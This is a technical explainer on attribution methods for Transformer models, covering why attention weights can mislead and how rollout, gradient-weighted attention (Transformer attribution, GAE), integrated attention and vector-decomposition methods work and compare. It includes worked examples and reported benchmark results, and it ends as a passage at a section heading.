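# Relevance propagation and gradient attribution for Transformers

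## What attention weights show and what they leave out

A Transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design, and nearly all current language models use some version of it. People who rely on such a model often want to know which parts of an input produced a particular prediction, such as which words in a hospital discharge note led a classifier to report diabetes. They commonly use a heatmap, a copy of the input in which the colour behind each word shows that word's score.

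For years, researchers took these scores from the network's attention weights by default. A Transformer already computes the weights, they are positive and add up to 1, and they are easy to plot. But they are a poor default because they leave out much of what the network does with its inputs. Later methods capture some of what is missing by combining the weights with gradients, measuring how much each vector adds to a mixture, following a path of inputs away from a neutral baseline, or passing the prediction backward through the network one layer at a time.

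### The Transformer block

Text enters a Transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of learned numbers, to which the network adds information about the token's position. This gives one vector per position, and a stack of layers, or blocks, rewrites these vectors in turn. BERT-base, a Google language model studied in much of the early research, has 12 layers.

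A block begins with self-attention. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. Dividing it by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, stops the products from growing with the size of the vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates each row of these numbers and divides by the row's sum, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

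Z = QKᵀ/√d,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV.

The entry of A in row j and column i is an attention weight, the share of position i's value vector in the average computed at position j. The entries of Z are attention logits. An attention map is a picture of A or of one of its rows.

Each block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The block joins their outputs and multiplies them by another matrix. A residual connection then adds the block's input to the result, so the new vector at each position includes the old one as well as what attention gathered. Layer normalisation rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. A feed-forward network, which is two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them, then processes each position separately, followed by a second residual connection and normalisation. *Quantifying Context Mixing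 in Transformers* (2023) describes an encoder layer in this order and notes that the feed-forward networks hold most of an encoder's parameters. Many newer models normalise before the attention and feed-forward steps instead of after them.

After the last layer, a matrix turns one of the vectors into logits, one for each class or possible next token, and a softmax converts these into probabilities. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, but in a decoder, the type used in chat models, a mask restricts each position to itself and the ones before it.

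### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to a chosen number, called the target. The target is usually one output logit or the difference between two. For example, to explain why a model wrote "has" and not "have", the target would be the logit for "has" minus the logit for "have". The scores depend on the target, so the same sentence can have a different heatmap for each one.

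A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), following Jacovi and Goldberg, defines plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a review classifier has learned that films by a certain director get good reviews, and it relies only on the director's name. A heatmap that highlights the name is faithful, though it looks odd. If the heatmap highlighted "brilliant" instead, most readers would find it convincing and be misled about what the classifier used.

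The most direct check on an attribution is leave-one-out, which removes a token, runs the model again and records the change in the target. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference because it depends only on the function the model computes, not on how the model is arranged internally. It requires one run of the model per token, which takes a lot of compute for long inputs and large models.

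Gradient×Input is a cheap approximation that needs a single backward pass. The gradient of the target f with respect to a token's embedding x records how fast f changes as each coordinate of x changes. Gradient×Input multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds up:

score of token i = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢₖ.

If f were a weighted sum of its inputs, each score would equal the drop in f when that embedding is set to zero, and the scores would add up to f. But a Transformer is far from a weighted sum. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) describe Gradient×Input as a linearisation of the model and find it noisy on large models. Part of the problem comes from the attention and normalisation layers.

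### A two-token example

A small example shows how attention and contribution can differ. One query attends to two tokens with attention logits z = (ln 3, 0). The exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Each value is a single number, v = (1, 5), and the output is the target. A second version changes the sign of one value.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
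| Attention logit | ln 3 | 0 | |
| Attention weight | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Value | 1 | 5 | |
| Weight × value | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Value, signed variant | 1 | −5 | |
| Weight × value, signed variant | 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

The attention map gives token 1 three times the weight of token 2, but token 2 contributes 1.25 of the output of 2, or 62.5 per cent. In the signed variant, token 2's negative contribution is larger than token 1's positive one, so the output is below zero, but the attention map is the same.

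A token affects the output through its value and through its attention logit, which depends on the token's key. Some methods score the two separately, so in the example we count any score for the logit zᵢ towards token i.

### Four gaps in an attention map

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the mismatch from the two-token example in a real model. They rewrote the output of a head as a sum of terms, each an attention weight times a transformed input vector, and measured the length of each term. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT typically varied by only about 22 per cent around the average for their head, but the variation was not random. BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token, a marker between passages that carries no content, but the vectors there are short (weight and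 length have a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two roughly cancel. Common words also had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and a word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most frequent), while the weights showed almost no such pattern, at 0.06. A large weight on a separator or comma in a BERT attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model used anything from it. Measuring length is only a partial remedy, because length has no sign. In the signed variant of the two-token example, the terms have lengths 0.75 and 1.25, which don't show that the terms pull in opposite directions.

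The attention map leaves out the residual connection and the feed-forward network. If the residual path in the two-token example added 10 to the attention output of 2, the attention weights would describe a sixth of the sum. The feed-forward network then transforms that sum, and Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that located factual knowledge in feed-forward neurons.

A grammar test from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* shows how much this matters in practice. The test hides one word of a sentence, such as "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" shows that the hidden word is "do" and not "does". BERT chose correctly 96 per cent of the time. Because the test is designed so that no other word gives the answer, it is reasonable to infer that BERT used the cue word. Yet the raw attention weights from the hidden position identified the cue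 words less well than random scores did. Taking the lengths of the value vectors into account improved the result considerably.

An attention map is also the same for every output logit, because the network computes the attention weights before the logits. Suppose a final layer turns the example's output o into a "positive" logit equal to o and a "negative" logit equal to −o. Token 2 raises the positive logit by 1.25 and lowers the negative logit by the same amount, but its attention weight is 0.25 in both cases.

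Finally, attention weights are harder to trace to individual input tokens in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector at position 7 is the embedding of the seventh token. A few layers up, it also contains information from other tokens, so a weight on position 7 is no longer a weight on the seventh token alone. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT by taking the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to every input embedding and converting the sizes of those gradients into shares. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30 per cent of tokens were not the largest contributor to the vector at their own position.

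In the same paper, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings and recovered 93 per cent of the tokens by looking for the nearest embedding in the sentence. This is compatible with the finding on mixing, because a vector can keep a recognisable trace of its word while most of its content comes from elsewhere. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that gradient size measures sensitivity and leaves out the size of the input. That makes it a debatable measure of mixing, and the exact percentages it gives deserve less trust than the trend. Because of the mixing, a heatmap that colours words by last-layer attention weights credits each word with information that came from the whole sentence.

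### The dispute over attention as explanation

"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation", both published in 2019, disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and writers on both sides still cite them. Neither paper tested Transformers. Their main models used an older design in which a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) turns the tokens into vectors, and a single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors for the classifier.

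Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each input by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. With an LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients lay mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, the average rose to between 0.5 and 0.79. Part of that rise comes from how they computed the gradients. They let no gradient flow through the attention computation, so in the simpler model the gradient at each word contains the word's weight as a factor. But the correlation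 with leave-one-out also rose, by about 0.375 on average. This fits the loss of word identity in Transformers, since attention tracks the importance of words fairly well as long as each vector stands for one word.

To test the second expectation, they shuffled each input's attention weights a hundred times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even where one word had held most of the weight. The positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because a few words decide them. They then searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In many cases, the difference was close to the maximum their measure allows. For one negative film review, the original attention is on "waste" and the adversarial attention is on "was", but the classifier's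 output is 0.01 with both.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the rest of their argument. They argued that the model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, and that Jain and Wallace broke this connection by replacing the weights separately for each input. An average film review has about 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same answer. The weights the model computed can still be *an* explanation without being the only one.

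They added four tests of their own:

- They froze the weights to be uniform and retrained. On a news-topic task the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) went from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and the task could not settle anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies by chance. On short film-review sentences it varied little. On the negative diabetes cases it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable.
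- They gave the LSTM's weights, fixed, to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes this network reached 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with uniform ones.
- They trained a complete adversarial model, with predictions close to the original's and attention far from it. It diverged less than the input-by-input adversaries had. As guides for the simple network its weights did badly on full film reviews (0.700 against 0.905), though on the anemia task they did as well as the originals.

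The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights contain enough information about which words tend to matter to help another model. The weights can still give the wrong ranking for a particular prediction, as they do in the two-token example. The correlation result, which both sides accept, matters most for judging a single heatmap. Jain and Wallace themselves cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either, and that a trained attention layer might never produce their adversarial weights.

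Brunner and colleagues proved that if a Transformer's input has more than d + 1 tokens, where d is now the length of a head's value vectors (64 in BERT-base), then in general infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output. For instance, if a third token is added to the example so that the values are (1, 5, 3), the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) both produce 2. Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and studying the rest, which they call effective attention. This removes the peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) tightens the definition in the spirit of Wiegreffe and Pinter by counting an alternative set of weights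 only if the head could produce it from its own queries and keys.

Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a legal case, offers attention over the sentences of the case as "some useful explanation" and checks it by deleting the top-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This deletion test gives the attention map its value as evidence. Others doubt that the effort is worthwhile. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

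### Attention rollout

The first widely used fix, attention rollout, still relies on attention weights but traces them back to the input. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Its attention was close to uniform above the third layer, so a map of the last layer was nearly useless. Rollout treats each weight as the fraction of a token's information that passes from one position to another, and follows these fractions through all the layers.

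It works in three steps. First, average the attention matrices of all heads in layer l into one matrix A(l). Second, account for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector straight up, by adding an identity matrix I and halving so that the rows still add up to 1:

Â(l) = 0.5 A(l) + 0.5 I.

Third, multiply the layers together, starting from C(0) = I:

C(l) = Â(l) C(l−1).

Row j of C(l) gives each input token's share of the vector at position j after layer l. Information can travel from a token to a position along many routes. The product of the weights along a route gives that route's share, and the matrix multiplication sums these shares over all routes. For a classifier, the heatmap is the row for the position used to predict the class.

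Rollout needs a full square attention matrix, so suppose the two-token example comes from a decoder, with the query at token 2 and token 1 able to attend only to itself. Then A has the rows (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25), and Â has the rows (1, 0) and (0.375, 0.625). After one layer, rollout ranks token 2 first, with 0.625, because of the 0.5 added for the residual path. This agrees with the contributions in the example only by coincidence, since rollout doesn't use the values 1 and 5 and would give the same result if they were swapped. After a second identical layer, token 1 leads with 0.61, and its share rises to 0.76 after three layers and more than 0.99 after twelve. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own experiments used encoders, warned that the mask in a decoder biases attention towards early tokens and that rollout multiplies this bias layer by layer. They advised correcting for the number of positions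 each token can see before applying rollout to a decoder.

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual path contribute equally in every layer of every model, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls unjustified. It also simplifies by averaging the heads, which can differ greatly in how much they matter to the output. You et al. list other omissions, chiefly the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Rollout's scores are never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against a prediction.

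Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each hidden vector to each input token. The strength of a single route is then its smallest weight instead of the product of all its weights. Computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens for attention flow and with the square for rollout, and rollout became the more common choice. In their tests, both methods agreed with gradients and with a form of leave-one-out better than raw attention did, though *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that they were compared only with raw attention. Rollout still attracts theoretical work, such as *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026).

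Rollout accounts for the mixing of words across layers and, crudely, for the residual path, but it gives the same map for an input whichever output logit is being explained. A gradient does depend on the target logit, and there was early evidence that combining it with attention weights helps. In 2019 Serrano and Smith removed tokens in order of importance and measured how soon the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* reports that their rankings by attention weight combined with its gradient predicted the important words better than rankings by the weight alone.

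## Weighting attention maps by gradients

An attention weight's effect on the prediction depends on how the network then uses the value vector it multiplies. The gradient of the target with respect to the weight measures this effect. In the two-token example, the output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, so its gradient with respect to the weights (a₁, a₂) is the values (1, 5). Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the contributions of the two tokens, (0.75, 1.25). For the "negative" logit, which is minus the output, the gradient is (−1, −5) and both scores change sign. The attention map is the same for both logits, so only the gradient makes the scores specific to the target.

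The same thing happens inside a full model. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the target f with respect to a head's output at position j. That output is the sum of Aⱼᵢvᵢ over all tokens i, so

∂f/∂Aⱼᵢ = gⱼ · vᵢ,

and the weight times its gradient is Aⱼᵢ(gⱼ · vᵢ). Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of such weighted vectors. The gradient instead picks out the part of each vector that moves the target, and keeps its sign. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that the gradient also takes in all the processing after the attention layer, including the final classifier, which rollout ignores. But it is only a slope at the current weights, and it treats each weight as free to move alone, although the softmax forces them to add up to 1.

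### Grad-CAM on the last attention layer

Grad-CAM is an older method for convolutional image networks. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the target output over that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero. The method doesn't carry over directly to Transformer classifiers, which usually predict from only the classification token, an extra token added to the input. The final vectors of all other tokens then have a gradient of zero. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf therefore used the last layer's attention weights from the classification token as the feature maps, one per head.

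Averaging the gradient discards its differences between tokens. In the example, the average of (1, 5) is 3, which gives scores of (2.25, 0.75), the same ranking as the attention weights. The averaged gradient can make one head count more than another, but it can't reorder the tokens within a head. *GMAR* (2025) has the same restriction because it also uses gradients to weight whole heads, before applying rollout across the layers.

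### Transformer attribution

The main proposal in the same paper, which its authors later called Transformer attribution, scores each attention weight separately and covers every layer. They presented it at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Give the target logit a relevance of 1 and pass this backward through the network, with each layer dividing it among its inputs, until every attention weight has a relevance.
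2. Compute the gradient of the target with respect to every attention weight.
3. In each head, multiply the two entry by entry and set negative products to zero. Then average over heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

If R(l) is the relevance of layer l's attention weights, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and⁺ sets negative entries to zero, then

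Ā(l) = I + meanₕ((∇A(l) ⊙ R(l))⁺),  C = Ā(L) ··· Ā(2) Ā(1).

The heatmap is the classification token's row of C. For an image, the last step arranges the scores in the patch grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. When dividing relevance, step 1 must also rescale it at residual connections and matrix products, partly to keep the values from growing extremely large.

In the example, multiplying relevance by the gradient counts each token's value twice. The relevance rule first gives the weights a₁ and a₂ relevances of 0.375 and 0.625, their shares of the output. It gives the values the same amounts, so the rescaling halves them all, leaving the weights with 0.1875 and 0.3125. Multiplying by the gradient (1, 5) gives about (0.19, 1.56). Token 2's score is now more than eight times token 1's, although the token contributes only 1.67 times as much to the output, because its value of 5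 enters through both the relevance and the gradient. Achtibat and colleagues describe the method more generally as approximating a mean squared relevance. In a single layer like this one, the squaring also removes the value's sign before the clipping in step 3.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested the method mainly on ViT-Base, a Vision Transformer that treats each 16 × 16-pixel patch of an image as a token. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which are photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked pixels in order of their scores and recorded the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent. If the heatmap is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first, giving a small area, and slowly when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first, giving a large area.

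| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with object outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The last column comes from 4,276 images with hand-drawn object outlines. Transformer attribution led on every measure, but it beat rollout by only about one point when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. Grad-CAM did worse than raw attention on every measure. In a text test, BERT classified film reviews, and the tokens ranked highest by Transformer attribution were a closer match than those of the other methods to the passages human annotators had marked. The outline and review tests measure agreement with people, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of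 faithfulness.

The masking test gives some evidence that the method responds to the target class. When the gradient came from the correct class instead of the predicted class, the areas improved to 16.04 and 55.04, while those of the ordinary relevance methods hardly changed. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights worsened the results to 18.23 and 52.88. Using only the last layer gave 18.01 and 52.43, so following attention through all the layers helped moderately.

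In a later variant, *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) kept the formula but included only heads that usually attend to a grammatically related word, such as a verb's subject, or to a fixed relative position, such as the next word. They reported better results than eight other methods on classification and question answering. However, this variant may leave out heads that the model depends on but that fit neither description.

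### Dropping the relevance and adding cross-attention

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself:

Ā = meanₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺).

Later papers call this method GAE. It starts with a matrix R = I and updates it at every layer, from first to last, by

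R ← R + ĀR,

which gives the same result as multiplying the matrices I + Ā across layers. In the two-token example, Ā has the entries (0.75, 1.25), exactly the contributions. The identity needs care in a decoder, where the position making the prediction is also an input token. If the query sits at token 2, the identity adds 1 to token 2's score whatever the target is.

The authors' main aim was to cover models with cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. A model that answers questions about pictures may let its text tokens attend to image regions this way. Call the sequence with the queries s and the other one q. GAE keeps a matrix for each pairing. R(s,s) and R(q,q) start as identities, and R(s,q) and R(q,s) start at zero because nothing has passed between the sequences yet. When s attends to itself, its tokens mix both their own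 content and whatever they have already taken from q:

R(s,s) ← R(s,s) + Ā R(s,s),  R(s,q) ← R(s,q) + Ā R(s,q).

When s attends to q, the update must allow for the mixing that has already happened within each sequence, and for any content from s that q already carries:

R(s,q) ← R(s,q) + R̄(s,s)ᵀ Ā R̄(q,q),  R(s,s) ← R(s,s) + Ā R(q,s).

The bar on R̄ means that GAE has normalised the matrix by subtracting the identity, rescaling each row to sum to 1 and adding the identity back. Without this step, the small gradients would make the mixing between tokens negligible compared with the identity. In an encoder–decoder model, such as a translation system, the encoder never attends to the decoder, so only the matrix from decoder to encoder is needed. Each row of that matrix explains one output position.

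The 2021 experiments covered three kinds of model. LXMERT answers questions about images using separate text and image streams joined by cross-attention. On 10,000 questions, Chefer and colleagues removed image regions or words in order of their scores and measured accuracy as before. When they removed the highest-scoring image regions first, the area under the accuracy curve was 51.10 for GAE, 52.75 for an adapted Transformer attribution and 54.17 for raw attention. These gaps are small partly because the model can often answer from the question alone. When they removed words, GAE and Transformer attribution were nearly equal, at 21.61 and 21.68, and raw attention did much worse, at 32.56. GAE and Transformer attribution also had similar results on VisualBERT, which joins text and image into one sequence.

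The largest gain came on DETR, an object detector whose decoder has one position for each possible object. The evaluation turned each detected object's heatmap into a mask and compared it with the object's true outline on 5,000 photographs. Average precision was 13.1 for GAE, 7.2 for Transformer attribution and 0.1 for rollout. These figures exclude small objects and use a required overlap lowered from 0.5 to 0.2. With a stricter threshold, GAE was only two to three times better than chance, so its masks were rough even though it clearly outperformed the other methods.

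On ViT, dropping the relevance made almost no difference, with areas of 17.32 and 54.61 without it and 17.03 and 54.16 for Transformer attribution. GAE needs only the attention weights and their gradients, while relevance propagation needs separate code for each kind of layer, and the authors recommended leaving relevance propagation out. GAE spread widely, and Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, list uses in ultrasound cancer diagnosis, genome sequencing and fake audio detection.

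### Integrating over the attention weights

A gradient can be zero even when a token matters. Suppose the step after the attention layer caps the layer's output at 1. The output in the example is 2, so a small change in either attention weight has no effect after the cap, and GAE gives both tokens a score of zero.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, avoid this by averaging the gradient as one layer's attention weights grow from zero to their actual values. For head h,

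Attrₕ = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα,

where F is the target as a function of that layer's weights. In the capped example, the gradient is (1, 5) until α reaches 0.5, then zero. Its average is (0.5, 2.5) and the scores are (0.375, 0.625), which add up to the capped output of 1. Without the cap, the gradient never changes and the result is again (0.75, 1.25). In practice, they replaced the integral with a sum over 20 steps, which took about a second for 128 tokens on BERT-base.

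Hao and colleagues tested the scores by removing heads. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two highest-scoring heads in every layer, but the model still performed well when they kept only those two. With 10 per cent of all heads left, BERT got about 60 per cent of answers right when judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 40 per cent when they chose the heads using an existing gradient-based score. This is good evidence that the scores identify important heads, but it doesn't test whether they rank words correctly.

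The scores also apply to pairs of positions within a layer, not to input tokens. To connect the layers, Hao and colleagues kept only the strong links and joined them into a tree. In the tree for a review saying that a film "closely matched the spirit of a man and his work", the words in each part of the sentence connect to "has" or "spirit", which then join at "matched". The tree was built by a greedy search with a hand-set threshold, so a different threshold could give a different tree.

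Cui and Fan argue that integrating over attention weights alone is not valid, because the network computes the weights and the values from the same vectors. The calculation can be done, as the capped example shows, but their objection has some merit. A softmax can never produce a row of zeros, so most of the path runs through states the network cannot reach.

### What clipping removes

The signed variant of the example, with values (1, −5) and an output of −0.5, shows how much the treatment of negative numbers matters.

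| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight × value | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer attribution, before adding the identity | 0 | 0 |
| GAE, before adding the identity | 0.75 | 0 |
| Self-attention attribution (Hao and colleagues) | 0.75 | −1.25 |

GAE scores token 2 as zero even though that token makes the output negative, so only token 1 appears to matter in the heatmap. A reader can't distinguish a token that opposed the prediction from one the model ignored. Transformer attribution scores both tokens as zero because the relevance starts at 1 while the output is negative, so relevance and gradient have opposite signs. GAE also clips before it averages over heads. If one head contributes +1 through a token and another contributes −1, the two contributions cancel in the model, but GAE gives the token a score of 0.5.

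A simple precaution is to run GAE again on the competing logit. For the "negative" logit, the signed variant gives scores of (0, 1.25), and the two maps together show both contributions.

In 2026, *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, a critique of a related method for the image–text model CLIP, used the full gradient instead of only its positive part, and Cui and colleagues did the same inside GAE. On pictures with two kinds of animal, their signed maps showed the target and the other animal in opposite colours, whereas GAE often gave both positive scores. They also tried the gradient's absolute value, but the resulting maps did not distinguish the classes.

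The signed version often missed much of the object in pictures that contained only one. Cui and colleagues suggest that in these pictures the model's 999 other classes all compete for the same region, and their combined effect is unreadable. They got better maps by pasting a second animal into the picture, or by explaining the difference between two logits. In one case, a model classified a bird as a bald eagle, but the dataset labelled it a kite. The difference between the two logits showed that the white head counted towards "kite", and Cui and colleagues then found many bald eagles among the training images labelled as kites. This is a single case, but it shows a use that a map of one logit's positive evidence would not have.

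They also compared the signed version with GAE on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each joined to a picture of zebras. The two methods performed about equally when the highest-scoring patches were removed first. The signed version did clearly better when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first, because it removed the zebras first. This shows that it can identify opposing evidence, but every picture in the test contained such evidence by design.

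### Multiplying the maps across layers

Clipping is easy to undo, but Cui and Fan's main objection is to how GAE combines layers. They built a small model from three attention layers with residual connections and no nonlinear steps, and its output was 0.0955. In every layer, the attention weights plus the identity, multiplied by their full gradients, added up to exactly 0.0955, so each layer's map already divided up the whole output. The gradient at the first layer includes the effect of the layers above, and GAE counts that effect again when it multiplies the maps.

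The effect on the scores can be calculated from the study's numbers. The model has a classification token with an embedding of zero and two other tokens, which contribute 0.0439 and 0.0516 to the output. GAE gives them similar scores of 0.0483 and 0.0509. If the output is 100 times larger, at 9.55, which is more typical of a logit, the true contributions grow to 4.39 and 5.16, but GAE's scores become 19.5 and 26.4. These add up to almost five times the output, and the relative gap between the tokens also widens. The gradients grow with the logit while the identity term stays at 1, so terms that multiply several layers together gain weight. GAE scores should therefore be read as a ranking within one heatmap, and even their relative sizes should be treated with caution. The study is a preprint and its model is far simpler than a real Transformer, but the scaling problem follows from the GAE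 formula.

### Language models, feed-forward layers and image patches

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapts gradient weighting to language models that generate text one token at a time. Its method, Grad-ELLM, explains the logit of each new token separately. At each layer, it computes λᵢ(g · vᵢ) for every earlier token i, where g is the gradient at the attention output of the last position, and sets negative results to zero. It then combines the layers' scores without multiplying the maps together, which avoids Cui and Fan's objection.

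Huang and Chan found the softmax too sharply peaked, so they compute the factor λᵢ by rescaling the match between query and key, instead of using the attention weight. The worst-matching token gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the two-token example, the attention logits (ln 3, 0) become (1, 0), and the scores are also (1, 0), so token 2 scores 0 even though it provides 62.5 per cent of the output. The effect is extreme with only two tokens, but in any input the worst match at a layer scores zero there, however large its value vector. On Llama with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed the tokens it had scored highly. When the test kept those tokens and removed the others, no method was consistently best.

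None of these methods assigns scores inside the feed-forward layers. Those layers influence the scores because the gradient passes back through them, but a heatmap can't show which of their neurons mattered. Achtibat and colleagues object that such methods therefore explain only a fraction of the model. In a ViT, attention works on whole image patches, so the heatmap starts as a coarse grid, and enlarging it to the size of the picture adds no detail. Achtibat and colleagues also found checkerboard patterns in these maps, so the edges of a highlighted region may not match the edges of what the model used.

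## Decomposing how tokens mix in each layer

Gradient weighting uses a slope, which describes how the target would respond to a small change. Another family of methods splits a layer's output into the vectors that each token adds to it, without using a slope. In the two-token example, these vectors are the single numbers 0.75 and 1.25. In a real layer, they have hundreds of coordinates and can point in any direction. The methods differ mainly in how they turn each vector into a score.

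### A block's output as a sum of vectors

An attention block consists of self-attention together with its residual connection and layer normalisation. Before the normalisation, the result is already a sum over tokens: the weighted value vectors plus the position's own previous vector. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Only the division by σ is an obstacle to splitting the result, because σ depends on all the tokens together. But once the network has processed an input, σ is a known number, and so are the attention weights. With both held fixed, the output at position j is exactly

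yⱼ = Σᵢ Tⱼ(xᵢ) + b,

where each input position i has one transformed vector,

Tⱼ(xᵢ) = (1/σⱼ) N Σₕ Aʰⱼᵢ Wʰ xᵢ, with (1/σⱼ) N xⱼ added if i = j.

The matrix Wʰ combines head h's value matrix with that head's part of the output matrix. N is the linear part of the normalisation (subtracting the mean and rescaling the coordinates), and b collects the biases. This form of the block comes from *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021).

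The sum is exact for a given input, but its terms don't predict how the output would change if a token were removed, because removing it also changes the attention weights and σ. If we delete token 1 from the example, token 2 receives all the attention and the output rises from 2 to 5. Leave-one-out therefore gives token 1 a score of −3, while its term in the sum is +0.75. Every method in this section that relies on the sum has this limitation, as does relevance propagation that holds attention weights constant.

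### Scoring the vectors by length

The simplest score is the length of each vector, which Kobayashi and colleagues first applied to attention alone. It gives (0.75, 1.25) in both versions of the example.

Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 study analyzed the whole block, including the residual connection, which changes the results a great deal. Suppose the query sits at token 2 and the residual path adds 10, as in the earlier illustration. Token 2's vector is then 11.25, while token 1's is still 0.75. In the language models they studied, they likewise found that mixing between tokens affects the vectors less than earlier work had assumed. They offered this as an explanation for reports that models often perform well even after researchers discard the models' learned attention patterns.

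*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual vector already contains much context by the middle layers, so comparing it with the other vectors understates the mixing. The two positions are compatible, because each layer may change a vector only slightly and the vector can still consist mostly of information from other positions after twelve layers.

Scores for one layer have to be combined with those for the other layers to measure the influence of input tokens. GlobEnc (2022) takes the lengths from the whole attention block, includes the second residual connection and normalisation, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, lists GlobEnc's main omissions: the feed-forward network itself, the classifier on top of the model, and the information lost by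 reducing each vector to one number per layer.

### ALTI

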